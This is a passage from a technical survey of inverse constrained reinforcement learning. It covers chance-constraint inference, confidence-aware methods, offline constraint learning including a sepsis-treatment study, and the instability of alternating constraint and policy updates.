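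Xu and Liu report that the predicted cost distributions on the grids had higher means and variances for riskier actions. This supports the ranking of actions but not the predicted probabilities. They don't compare the predicted cost quantiles with the costs that occurred, which would be a simple check because about a quarter of trajectories should have costs above the predicted VaR_0.25.

### Learning a chance constraint from demonstrations

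A learner that infers a chance constraint has to find both the limit and how often the expert may exceed it. If the expert uses 2 units of energy on 80% of trajectories and 6 units on the rest, the rule could be "never use more than 6" or "use more than 3 at most 20% of the time". The reward can help distinguish them. If the 6-unit trajectories have higher reward, an expert under the first rule would choose them every time, so only the second rule explains why the expert usually uses 2 units.

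McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, infer a set of forbidden states together with the expert's risk tolerance. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, an action is allowed if

p(s̄|s,a) ≤ ψ(s̄) for every forbidden state s̄,

where ψ(s̄) is the highest acceptable probability of landing in s̄ on the next step. The method adds forbidden states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's greedy search does, and sets a threshold for each. The likelihood comes from the causal-entropy policy.

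Lowering the risk threshold ψ forbids more actions, and forbidding actions the expert never took raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The maximum-likelihood threshold is therefore the largest risk in the demonstrations. If the expert's actions had a 1%, 2% and 5% chance of landing in a ditch, the learner sets ψ to 5%. A single careless action can therefore raise ψ permanently.

The rule also limits the risk for only one step and one forbidden state at a time. An agent that takes a 5% risk at each of 20 steps ends up in the ditch on 64% of trajectories. An action with a 4% chance of reaching each of ten forbidden states would pass a 5% threshold, although its total risk is 40%.

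McPherson and colleagues' method needs a finite list of states, so a version for robots would have to define forbidden regions and estimate the chance of entering them. Recent work on continuous control has taken other directions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, learn hard constraints, so there is no risk threshold to infer.

### A confidence level inside the constraint network

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose the confidence ξ that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. They interpret φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Because the learner doesn't know this fraction, their algorithm, CA-ICRL, gives it a Beta distribution, as VICRL does for single steps. It then works as follows:

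1. A transformer network compares trajectory τ with each demonstration in turn and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible".
2. Adding up the votes, and adding 1 to each total, gives the parameters u and v of the Beta distribution.
3. The algorithm takes the (1 − ξ) quantile of this distribution as its estimate φ*(τ), so that P(φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ)) = ξ.
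4. The constraint step puts φ* in place of φ in the maximum-entropy likelihood and adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable.
5. The policy step uses PPO-Lagrange with 1 − φ*(τ) as the cost, and the loop repeats.

If all n demonstrations count fully toward "feasible" and none toward "infeasible", the distribution is Beta(n+1, 1) and φ* = (1 − ξ)^(1/(n+1)), which is the highest value the network can output for any trajectory.

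| Demonstrations | ξ = 30% | ξ = 70% | ξ = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.965 | 0.887 | 0.794 |
| 150 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.985 |

Requiring a higher confidence level lowers φ* and makes the constraint stricter, while more demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level. VICRL doesn't adjust for the amount of data in this way. But CA-ICRL counts every demonstration as separate evidence, so 100 nearly identical recordings can raise the confidence as much as 100 varied ones.

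#### Detecting too few demonstrations

With few demonstrations, the constraint is so strict that the policy earns little reward. Subramanian and colleagues therefore have the user set a target reward as well as a confidence level. If the trained policy falls short of the target, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again.

A low reward can have other causes, though, such as a poorly trained policy. The target may also be impossible, because the expert already earns the most that the true constraint allows, and a policy that obeys an equally strict constraint can't earn more on average. The stopping rule is also biased toward constraints that are too loose, since they let the policy earn more and make the process stop sooner. The user is therefore more likely to stop on an unsafe constraint than the stated confidence implies.

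CA-ICRL also assumes a known reward, a simulator for training and an expert who makes no mistakes. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that the final policy obeys the true constraint. It is slow because it compares every policy trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two A100 processors.

### Robot experiments with different confidence levels

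Subramanian and colleagues used the same five robots as Xu and Liu, with twice as much noise (a standard deviation of 0.2), and repeated each experiment 50 times. To produce demonstrations, they trained PPO-Lagrange on the true constraint and kept only the trajectories that obeyed it. This filter suits a method that assumes a perfect expert, but it removes the violating trajectories a learner would need to infer a chance constraint.

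With ξ at 70%, CA-ICRL's violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. CA-ICRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than the classifier, the GAIL-style method, MECL and VICRL. In tests after training, 34 of the 40 comparisons of reward or violations on the robots were significant at the 5% level, and five of the six exceptions involved the pendulum. CA-ICRL also did better than ISCL on Ant and HalfCheetah, and better than the four main baselines on highway driving.

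Subramanian and colleagues tested the effect of the confidence level ξ by training CA-ICRL on Walker with 150 demonstrations and ξ at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher levels led to fewer violations and less reward. They found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance across their tasks.

They then fixed ξ at 80% and used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. On Walker, the violation rate fell below 20% in all three cases, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The other robots followed the same pattern, except that the pendulum's violation rate was high. Raising the target reward on Walker from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. Using more than 300 demonstrations, even 20,000, brought little further benefit.

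### Calibration of the confidence level

A 70% confidence level is calibrated if the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one in about 70% of attempts. Subramanian and colleagues don't measure this and instead treat violation rates below 30% as confirmation. But a violation rate also depends on where the policy goes. A constraint that is too loose causes no violations if the policy never enters the states it wrongly allows, and a constraint that is always far too strict would also produce a low violation rate.

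The training objective doesn't ensure calibration either, because the likelihood depends on the Beta distribution only through φ*. With 150 demonstrations, the network can output φ* = 0.9 at ξ = 70% by assigning about 10 votes to "feasible", or at ξ = 90% by assigning about 21. Both give the same likelihood, so a flexible network could learn the same constraint at either level. The confidence level also applies to one trajectory at a time. If a constraint has ten separate forbidden regions and the learner's errors in them are independent, 70% confidence in each gives a 3% chance that the learned constraint is strict enough in all ten.

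Violations did fall as the requested confidence level ξ rose, so the level had an effect in practice. The robots' constraints also have a single boundary, so the errors at different points probably rise and fall together. This makes ξ a useful control for caution, but it doesn't show that a constraint learned at the 70% level has a 70% chance of forbidding everything beyond the true boundary. The benchmark would allow a direct test, since that boundary is known. One could learn the constraint from 50 fresh sets of demonstrations and count how often it forbids everything beyond the boundary. At the 70% level, the count should be about 35, give or take 3.

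Subramanian and colleagues checked the calibration of the feasibility predictions by simulating 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot and comparing the predicted probabilities with the true labels. CA-ICRL had a lower calibration error than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum. This tests whether trajectories with a predicted feasibility of 0.8 are feasible 80% of the time, not whether the whole constraint is strict enough. If the predictions are the cautious values φ*, they should be somewhat too low on average.

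*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) attaches the probability to a planned trajectory. Like CF-KKT, the method uses places where the expert passed up an improvement. The trajectory must be touching the constraint's boundary there, and the direction of the forgone improvement gives the boundary's orientation. The method then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and plans new trajectories that satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ.

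Chou and colleagues call this probability requirement a chance constraint. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the probability describes uncertainty about the constraint. A Gaussian process relates nearby points, so the planner can calculate the probability for a whole trajectory. With the usual covariance functions, its uncertainty returns to the prior far from the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues applied the method to a car, a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions and a robot arm. The method needs known dynamics, and the stated probability is exact only if the true constraint is a typical draw from the chosen Gaussian process.

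Conformal prediction does not need a correct prior. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a robot carrying a bottle should switch to a backup controller. In constraint inference, one could score n known unsafe trajectories by how safe the network rates them and set the warning threshold at the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th lowest score. A new unsafe trajectory then falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Nine unsafe examples are enough for 90%, and 99 for 99%. But someone has to record and label those examples. The guarantee also requires new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and training a policy against the threshold changes that distribution.

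## Learning constraints from recorded data alone

Without a simulator, the learner can compute the expert's half of MECL's likelihood gradient, but it can't run the policy to get the other half. It therefore lacks examples of behaviour with higher reward than the expert's, which the constraint network needs to learn where to put a cost. With demonstrations alone, the gradient would only push φ up, and the network would eventually allow everything.

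Instead of collecting new trajectories during training, offline methods use a log of other agents' behaviour or trajectories from a model trained on recordings. SafeQIL, from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, uses neither and still collects new trajectories during training.

### A fast route and a slow one

Suppose a log holds 100 delivery trips of ten steps each. The fast route has four stretches of road and the slow route has seven. The agent earns 1 point for every step it spends waiting at the destination, so a fast trip earns 6 points and a slow one 3. The expert made 60 of the trips and always took the slow route. Other drivers made the remaining 40, taking each route 20 times.

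If the expert wanted the reward and knew about the fast route but didn't take it, at least one of the route's four stretches must be forbidden. We can't tell from the log which one. Waiting at the destination must be allowed, because the expert does that too. If another recording showed the expert joining the fast route at its last stretch, we would know that stretch is allowed, leaving three candidates.

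Without the 20 fast trips, the log contains no trip with a higher reward than the expert's. The learner then can't tell whether the fast route is forbidden, open but unknown to the drivers, or nonexistent. A constraint network would still output a φ for those stretches if given them as input, but the value would be pure extrapolation.

The log doesn't have to contain a complete fast trip, though. If one driver took the first two stretches and turned off, and another joined at the third, the learner can combine the two recordings into a route that nobody drove from end to end.

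### Estimating a policy that earns more than the expert

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, use this reasoning in an algorithm called ICSDICE. ICSDICE describes a policy by its visit distribution ρ(s,a), the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Weighting each logged step by the density ratio w(s,a) = ρ(s,a)/ρ_O(s,a), where ρ_O is the log's visit distribution, makes the log look like the policy's own data. In the route example, a policy that always takes the fast route has the following ratios.

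| Step | Share of log | Share under fast policy | Density ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each fast stretch | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Each slow stretch | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting at destination | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Only waiting earns reward, so the reweighted log gives an average of 0.36 × 1.67 = 0.6 points per step, or 6 per trip, without driving the route again. Reweighting whole trajectories would be much less stable, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

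The learner doesn't know the better policy in advance, so it has to find the ratios by optimisation. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the problem is

maximise E_ρ[r(s,a)] − ζ D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_O) over ρ ≥ 0,

subject to ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ 0 for every s and a, and

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) p(s|s′,a′) for every s.

The first condition keeps the policy away from every pair with a positive cost, which corresponds to a budget of zero. The second is a flow condition, where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. It requires that an agent be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state. Without this condition, the learner could put all the weight on waiting and credit an agent that never drives with 10 points per trip.

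D_f measures how far ρ is from the log, and ζ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Suppose D_f is half the average of (w−1)² over the log. The best policy in the route example then takes the fast route on every trip when ζ = 0.12, but on only 30% of trips when ζ = 1. If only one of the 100 logged trips had been fast, the best policy for ζ = 0.12 would take the fast route on 7% of trips, because the penalty discourages the learner from relying heavily on one recording.

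In methods of this kind, the solver handles the flow condition with a multiplier V(s) for each state, which acts as an estimate of future reward. For the squared penalty above, the solution is

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 + e(s,a)/ζ), where e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

A recorded step gets more weight if it turned out better than V predicted and less if it turned out worse. The learner can estimate everything in this formula from the recorded steps and the states that followed them.

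### Fitting the constraint

Quan and colleagues call a visit distribution superior if some policy can produce it and it yields more reward than the expert's. The expert has the highest reward of any policy that obeys the constraint, so a policy that produces a superior distribution must violate the constraint. If the budget is zero, that policy must visit at least one state-action pair with a positive cost, and the expert never visits such pairs. The learner therefore assigns a positive cost to at least one pair that the superior policy visits and the demonstrations don't contain.

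In the route example, a cost on the second fast stretch is enough. The condition ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ 0 then excludes the whole fast route, so the best remaining policy takes the slow one and no superior distribution is left.

The argument depends on the expert being optimal and the constraint being hard. An expert who didn't know about the fast route would produce the same log as one who was forbidden to take it, which would lead to a false constraint. If the constraint instead allows a positive cost budget, a policy could earn more reward than the expert just by taking the expert's own costly steps more often, so the demonstrations might already contain every costly state-action pair.

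Quan and colleagues also encourage sparse distributions so that the constraint transfers to other tasks. Sparsity helps the learner avoid treating harmless steps as violations, but it doesn't identify which fast stretch is forbidden. If the closure is on the third stretch and the learner blocks the second, a driver who joins the road halfway along will drive through the closure.

ICSDICE also discounts the logged distribution. All steps in a raw log have equal weight, whereas ρ gives more weight to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, a step 100 steps into a trajectory should have 37% of the weight of the first.

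Some offline methods require people to label bad behaviour. *SafeDICE* (2023) uses density ratios to imitate a log of good and bad behaviour while excluding anything that resembles a set of labelled bad demonstrations. ICSDICE uses reward instead of labels to find violations, so it can miss a forbidden action that brings no extra reward.

### What the other data must cover

Even with a known cost, offline learning depends on the data's coverage. In *Safe and Efficient*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove that their method's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data when the log has partial coverage. Such assumptions typically require the log to include the behaviour of a good, safe policy. Inferring a constraint is more awkward because the log must also include forbidden behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's.

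A log with more violations isn't necessarily more useful. If the violations all come from one fast road, they provide no information about a second one. In a random environment, a single high-reward trip may also have been lucky, and a policy that repeats it may earn no more reward on average than the expert.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE on five simulated robot tasks. The logs came from the ICSDICE benchmark and contained about 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from other policies. ICSDICE learned its constraint from both sets, whereas CF-KKT used only the expert steps. Zhang and colleagues also derived a constraint from the scores of SMODICE, an imitation method that compares the states an agent visits with the expert's. The last three columns give the number of violating steps in a 1,000-step test episode, averaged over ten seeds.

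| Task | Forbidden | Violations in non-expert data | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed limit | speed above 0.5 | 23% | 88 ± 117 | 87 ± 114 | 3 ± 1 |
| Ant, joint limit | fast joint movement | 37% | 82 ± 56 | 124 ± 85 | 15 ± 4 |
| Hopper | large foot angle | 55% | 111 ± 27 | 83 ± 63 | 18 ± 21 |
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 49% | 83 ± 59 | 313 ± 349 | 54 ± 49 |
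| Walker, speed limit | speed above 1 | 74% | 170 ± 107 | 38 ± 57 | 74 ± 56 |

ICSDICE performed worst on Walker, even though the Walker log had the largest share of violations. The tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of coverage, but the result does show that having many violations in the data is not enough for ICSDICE to perform well. Its policies did earn reward, collecting 1,257 points on the speed-limited Ant compared with 1,130 for CF-KKT.

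CF-KKT also used some of the non-expert data. To turn each constraint into a policy, Zhang and colleagues removed the steps that the constraint marked as unsafe and trained on the rest of the log. The table therefore compares constraints more than it compares complete offline systems. It also comes from Zhang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, while Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovers constraints accurately and outperforms their baselines.

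In another test, ICSDICE started with the form of the constraint and had to estimate only the position of a boundary, whose true value was −3. Its estimate was −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant. The HalfCheetah error may have the same cause as the problem of the four fast stretches. A robot running backwards has to cross every position on the way to the forbidden region, so a boundary anywhere along that path would explain why the expert stayed out.

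In four maze tasks, Zhang and colleagues marked as forbidden the 15% of positions to which each method gave the highest cost, then measured the overlap with the true obstacles, where 1 is again a perfect match. ICSDICE averaged 0.43, SMODICE 0.38 and CF-KKT 0.71. Because the 15% is fixed, this tests whether a method puts its costs in the right places but not whether it forbids the right amount.

### Treatment decisions in intensive care

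Hospitals have long records of expert decisions and can't let a learner experiment on patients. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, developed the Constraint Transformer mainly for treating sepsis. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The actions were doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

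Results from DDPG, an unconstrained learner, showed why constraints were needed. It recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 μg/kg/min, a level associated with higher mortality, in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for physicians. It also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for physicians.

Physicians consider a patient's history, so the method lets cost depend on that history as well as on the current state and dose. A transformer takes the record up to step t as input and outputs a cost cₜ. An additional attention layer processes the whole sequence and assigns each step a weight hₜ. The trajectory cost is the weighted sum C(τ) = Σₜ hₜcₜ.

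To replace the missing policy trajectories, Fang and colleagues train a second model on the physicians' records. It learns to predict the next dose and the patient's next state, given the reward still to come. They then ask it for an unusually high total reward, generate ten-step treatments and label all of them as violating. The constraint step maximises

E_V[log C(τ)] − E_D[log C(τ)],

where V is the generated data and D the physicians' data. Doubling every cost leaves this objective unchanged, so it determines which treatments cost more than others but not where a fixed budget should fall.

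As with CF-KKT's data, a predicted improvement in the generated data, here a rapid recovery, may be a modelling error. Exceptionally high reward is evidence of a violation only if physicians were already choosing the best permitted treatment.

#### The survival measure

Fang and colleagues score a policy by taking equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, then selecting the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. The score is the percentage of survivors in that half, so chance level is 50%. They tested several offline learners, including CDT, which is also based on a transformer. The table gives scores for both drugs combined, over ten seeds.

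| Learner | No constraint | Hand-written cost | Cost written by a language model | Constraint Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOCE | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| COptiDICE | 51.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 54.5 |
| CDT | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 |

The learned constraint raises CDT's score by only 1.1 points, from 58.9 to 60.0, which is less than the reported spread of about 1.5. The rest of the paper's headline gain of 8.85 points over DDPG, which scores 51.15, comes from using CDT instead of DDPG. The evidence is better for VOCE, where the gain was 5 points.

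Severity of illness could distort the score. Less ill patients tend to need less medication and are more likely to survive, so a policy that recommends low doses will resemble the treatment of survivors even if it would harm the sickest patients. With the learned constraint, CDT never recommended more than 0.11 μg/kg/min of vasopressor, which is near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2, and a patient in severe shock may need more. The constraint eliminated the dangerous doses and sudden changes, and Fang and colleagues consider it less conservative than the hand-written cost, under which CDT gave no vasopressor at all.

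The same problem affects their finding that mortality rises with learned cost. They interpret this as a sign that the cost reflects decision quality. But the cost also rises with organ failure and lactate levels, so it may partly measure how ill the patient already was.

### Checking a constraint without running the policy

The simplest check is to hold out some demonstrations and test whether the learned constraint allows them. This detects when the constraint wrongly forbids expert behaviour, but a network that allows everything would also pass.

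With labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, one can also measure the admission rate and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The admission rate is the share of recorded steps that the constraint allows, which should match the true share. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden step has a higher cost than a randomly chosen allowed one, so 0.5 is chance. Zhang and colleagues show why both are necessary. A version of CF-KKT trained only on generated trajectories had an average AUC of 0.78 but admitted no steps. The full method had an average AUC of 0.75, and its admission rate was within 12 percentage points of the true share on average. These tests used simulators with known constraints. A hospital would have to use rules that clinicians already agree on, such as dose limits, and these cover only part of what the network is meant to learn.

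A policy's cost can be estimated by reweighting the log as E_{ρ_O}[w(s,a) c(s,a)], but only if the weights describe a policy that could exist. If they put all the time on waiting at the destination, for example, the estimated cost of driving is zero. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a related failure in recent density-ratio methods. These methods improve their policies with a semi-gradient shortcut that changes the problem they solve, so their weights no longer give correct cost estimates. A policy could therefore appear to satisfy a constraint because the weights are wrong, even when the cost function is right. The paper proposes a correction and reports accurate cost estimates and the best results on DSRL, an offline benchmark.

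The sepsis study also shows that the ranking of policies can depend heavily on the estimator. Fang and colleagues compared ten policies using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. CDT with the learned constraint ranked first, at −3.51. It ranked last under a doubly robust estimator, which also uses a model of future reward, with a score of −3.08 compared with −1.55 for the next lowest policy. Importance sampling estimates can depend on very few patients. For example, a policy with an independent 50% chance of agreeing with physicians at each decision would match a full ten-step treatment for about one in 1,000 patients.

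In the dose comparison, the policy's vasopressor error relative to physicians was 1.13, compared with 0.32 for giving no drug. If the policy's doses never exceed 0.11, its error on the same patients and in the same units can be at most 0.43, the sum of 0.32 and 0.11. The reported error and the dose limit must therefore come from different units, patients or versions of the policy, and neither can support a claim about safety until this is resolved.

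## Instability of the alternating updates

Offline methods train on a fixed dataset, but when a learner has a simulator, its training data change as it learns. Each new constraint network leads to a new policy, which produces different trajectories for the next constraint step. The policy step also has to find the multiplier λ. The learner is therefore solving for the constraint, the policy and λ at once, and progress on any one of them changes the other two problems.

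### Three nested problems

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats constraint learning as a game with repeated calls to a constrained reinforcement-learning solver. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), write the game for a single task as

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: E_{π_E}[r(τ) − λc(τ)] − E_π[r(τ) − λc(τ)].

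The innermost problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward after subtracting λ times its cost. The middle problem is to find λ, which rises while the policy incurs more cost than the expert. The outermost problem is to find the cost function that best separates the policy from the expert. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the task as tri-level and call it inherently complex because its variables depend on each other.

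The outer problem gets correct data only if the inner problems are solved exactly. In the three-trajectory example, suppose φ(A) has fallen to 0.1, so that A has a constraint cost of 0.9. The likelihood gradient assumes a policy that takes A 16.6% of the time. The policy step instead weights A by exp(2 − 0.9λ), which gives the same percentage only if λ is 2.56.

| λ | Policy takes A | Policy takes B | Policy takes C |
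| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.404 | 0.149 |
| 2.56 | 0.166 | 0.610 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.715 | 0.263 |

The expert never takes A or C, so the constraint step pushes log φ down for each by its share in the table. With λ = 1, the push on A is almost three times as strong as it should be. With λ = 5, A nearly disappears from the data, and the push on C, which may be harmless, is 12 times as strong as the push on A. Anwar and colleagues prove that the policy step produces the distribution required for the gradient. However, their proof sets λ to zero for allowed trajectories and to infinity for forbidden ones, while PPO-Lagrange uses one λ for all trajectories.

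An undertrained policy causes similar errors because, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, the constraint step's estimate of the normalising constant Z depends on the current policy. If a half-trained robot often falls over and the expert never does, the gradient lowers φ for falling, whether or not a constraint forbids it.

Errors in the network also affect the policy. With γ = 0.99, raising c by 0.01 at every step raises the long-run discounted cost of every state by about 1. Until the auxiliary network that predicts future cost adjusts to this change, PPO reinforces actions according to outdated cost estimates.

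### Why the updates cycle

The updates can fail to converge even with exact costs and rewards. In round 2 of the soft-constraint example, A has a cost of 10, B has a cost of 0 and the budget is 1. A earns 1 more unit of reward than B, so a policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost always takes A when λ is below 0.1 and always takes B when λ is above 0.1. Neither is the correct policy, which takes A 10% of the time.

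Suppose each update changes λ by 0.01 times the cost above budget. Taking A for a round raises λ by 0.09, and taking B lowers it by 0.01. The policy therefore takes A for one round and B for the next nine, then repeats the cycle. Only the average of these policies over ten rounds is correct.

If the policy changes gradually, it circles the solution instead of jumping across it. Let x be the policy's cost above the budget and y the amount by which λ exceeds 0.1. The Lagrangian is then 1.1 − xy. The policy update lowers f(x,y) = xy and the multiplier update raises it, and the solution is x = y = 0. Ignoring the limits on x and λ, simultaneous gradient steps of 0.1 give

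x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x, so x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01. After 100 steps, the learner has circled the solution about one and a half times and is 64% further from it than when it started (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64).

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.01, the learner takes 1,000 steps to go as far round, and ends up 5% further away. Updating x first and then using its new value to update y keeps the distance almost constant, but the learner still keeps circling.

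Averaging the iterates helps in that case. Each step changes x by −0.1y, so the average of y over T steps is 10(x₀ − x_T)/T, which approaches zero if x stays bounded. The average of x also approaches zero. This is one reason to train the constraint network against a mixture of past policies instead of the latest one.

Randomness in the policy can also stop the cycling. If the policy chooses between A and B with maximum-entropy probabilities and β = 1, its share of A falls smoothly as λ rises, reaching 10% at λ = 0.32. Close to that value, each step of the same update rule removes 9% of the remaining error in λ. A higher β makes the policy favour reward more strongly and react more sharply to λ, and above about β = 22 the swings no longer die out. MECL's published settings use an entropy weight 1/β of 0.0, which corresponds to an infinite β, so MECL can't rely on this effect.

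### The multiplier and the mixture in soft-constraint learning

Gaurav and colleagues compared two versions of ISCL's constraint step on one of their 7-by-7 grids. One used a learned multiplier λ on the expert's budget, and the other used their usual fixed-weight penalty.

The learned multiplier λ oscillated during training. Gaurav and colleagues also tracked expert satisfaction, the percentage of demonstrations that stay within budget under the current cost function. It started high and then declined with the multiplier, but did not decline with the penalty.

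A delay in the multiplier's response would explain the difference. While the expert is within budget, λ falls towards zero, and little stops the network from raising the cost of the expert's steps. Once the expert goes over budget, λ has to climb before it has much effect. A fixed penalty applies in full as soon as the expert exceeds the budget.

The evidence comes from a single grid, and the curve for λ from a single seed. A lower learning rate for λ might have reduced the swings. The multiplier version's cost function, averaged over five seeds, was still reasonable, if noisy, and Gaurav and colleagues accept that this version is correct in principle. Its main fault was that it didn't settle, which makes it hard to know when to stop training.

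The mixture of past policies was also tested on two grids and two versions of CartPole. One variant trained the constraint network against only the latest policy. Another kept the mixture but removed the normalizing flow, which gives more weight to trajectories unlike the expert's.

| Environment | Latest policy only | Mixture without reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid A | diverged | no problem reported |
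| Grid B | no problem reported | slower than the full method |
| CartPole (Mid) | no problem reported | slower than the full method |
| CartPole (Move Right) | about the same | about the same |

Gaurav and colleagues say that training on the latest policy alone tends to diverge or cycle. The likely cause is the same forgetting that can affect MECL. If two shortcuts both earn more than the expert's route, the policy can alternate between them, because the cost of one may drift back down while the policy uses the other. A mixture of policies contains both shortcuts and can keep both costs high.

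The mixture requires the learner to store every past policy and rerun some of them in each round. The full method was best or close to best in all four environments, but its results on CartPole (Mid) varied considerably between seeds.

### Reusing an old policy's trajectories

MECL also uses old policies, but to save time. Training a new policy is slow, so MECL reuses each policy's trajectories for several constraint updates.

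Importance weights correct for the growing mismatch between the policy and the network. Call the network φ_old at the time of the policy step and φ_new after some updates, with matching policies π_old and π_new. Under the maximum-entropy model, the reward terms cancel and

π_new(τ)/π_old(τ) = ω(τ)/ω̄, where ω(τ) = φ_new(τ)/φ_old(τ) and ω̄ = E_{π_old}[ω(τ)] = Z_new/Z_old.

The learner can therefore estimate an average under the new policy by multiplying each old trajectory's contribution by ω(τ) and dividing by ω̄. Suppose φ(A) falls from 1 to 0.1 in the three-trajectory example. The weights are 0.1 for A and 1 for B and C, and their mean under the old shares, ω̄, is 0.401. Reweighting the old shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gives 0.166, 0.610 and 0.224, which are the correct shares under the new policy.

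An early draft by Anwar and colleagues uses whole-trajectory weights in this way. These weights vary enormously over long trajectories. If φ falls by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the trajectory's weight is 0.00004, so a trajectory on which φ hasn't changed has more than 20,000 times as much weight. The published version gives each step its own weight, φ_new(s,a)/φ_old(s,a), which is 0.99 in this example.

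This change requires two approximations, that the weight at a given step is unrelated to the weights at the other steps of the trajectory, and that Z barely changes, so ω̄ is about 1 and the learner can leave it out. In the three-trajectory example, leaving out ω̄ shrinks the policy's half of the gradient to 40% of its proper size. The push on A changes from −0.166 to −0.067, and the push on B from +0.390 to +0.755.

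Anwar and colleagues justify the second approximation with their early-stopping rule, which ends the updates when the KL divergence between the old and new policies becomes too large. But Z can change even when the divergence is small. If an update halves φ at every step of every trajectory, and all trajectories have the same length T, then every trajectory's weight falls by a factor of 2ᵀ, and so does Z. The maximum-entropy policy doesn't change, so the divergence is zero.

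### An error in the stopping rule

The rule uses both directions of the KL divergence. The forward divergence, KL(π_old ‖ π_new), averages over the old policy's trajectories, and the reverse divergence averages over the new policy's. Since the learner only has old trajectories, Anwar and colleagues estimate upper bounds from the weights:

forward KL ≤ 2 log ω̄,

reverse KL ≤ E_{π_old}[(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

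Updates stop if the forward bound exceeds 10 or the reverse bound exceeds 2.5.

The forward bound is wrong. Halving φ everywhere leaves the policy unchanged, so the forward KL is 0. But ω̄ is then 2⁻ᵀ, which makes the upper bound −2T log 2, or about −13.9 for ten-step trajectories, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

To get the exact expression, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies. It gives log π_old(τ) − log π_new(τ) = log ω̄ − log ω(τ), and averaging over the old policy's trajectories gives

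forward KL = log ω̄ − E_{π_old}[log ω(τ)].

This is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The error comes from the appendix, which defines ω as φ_old/φ_new in the forward derivation but then uses the formula for Z_new/Z_old that belongs to φ_new/φ_old. This flips the sign of the second term, and later steps turn the sum into 2 log ω̄. The conference version by Anwar and colleagues has the same bound. The bound is unnecessary, since the learner can estimate the exact expression from the same weights.

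The table compares the exact values with the printed bounds for three changes to the network.

| Change to φ | Forward KL | Printed forward bound | Reverse KL | Printed reverse bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 1 to 0.1 for A only | 0.62 | −1.83 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Halves at each of 10 steps | 0 | −13.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.99 to 0.995 at each of 1,000 steps | 0 | 10.1 | 0 | 0 |

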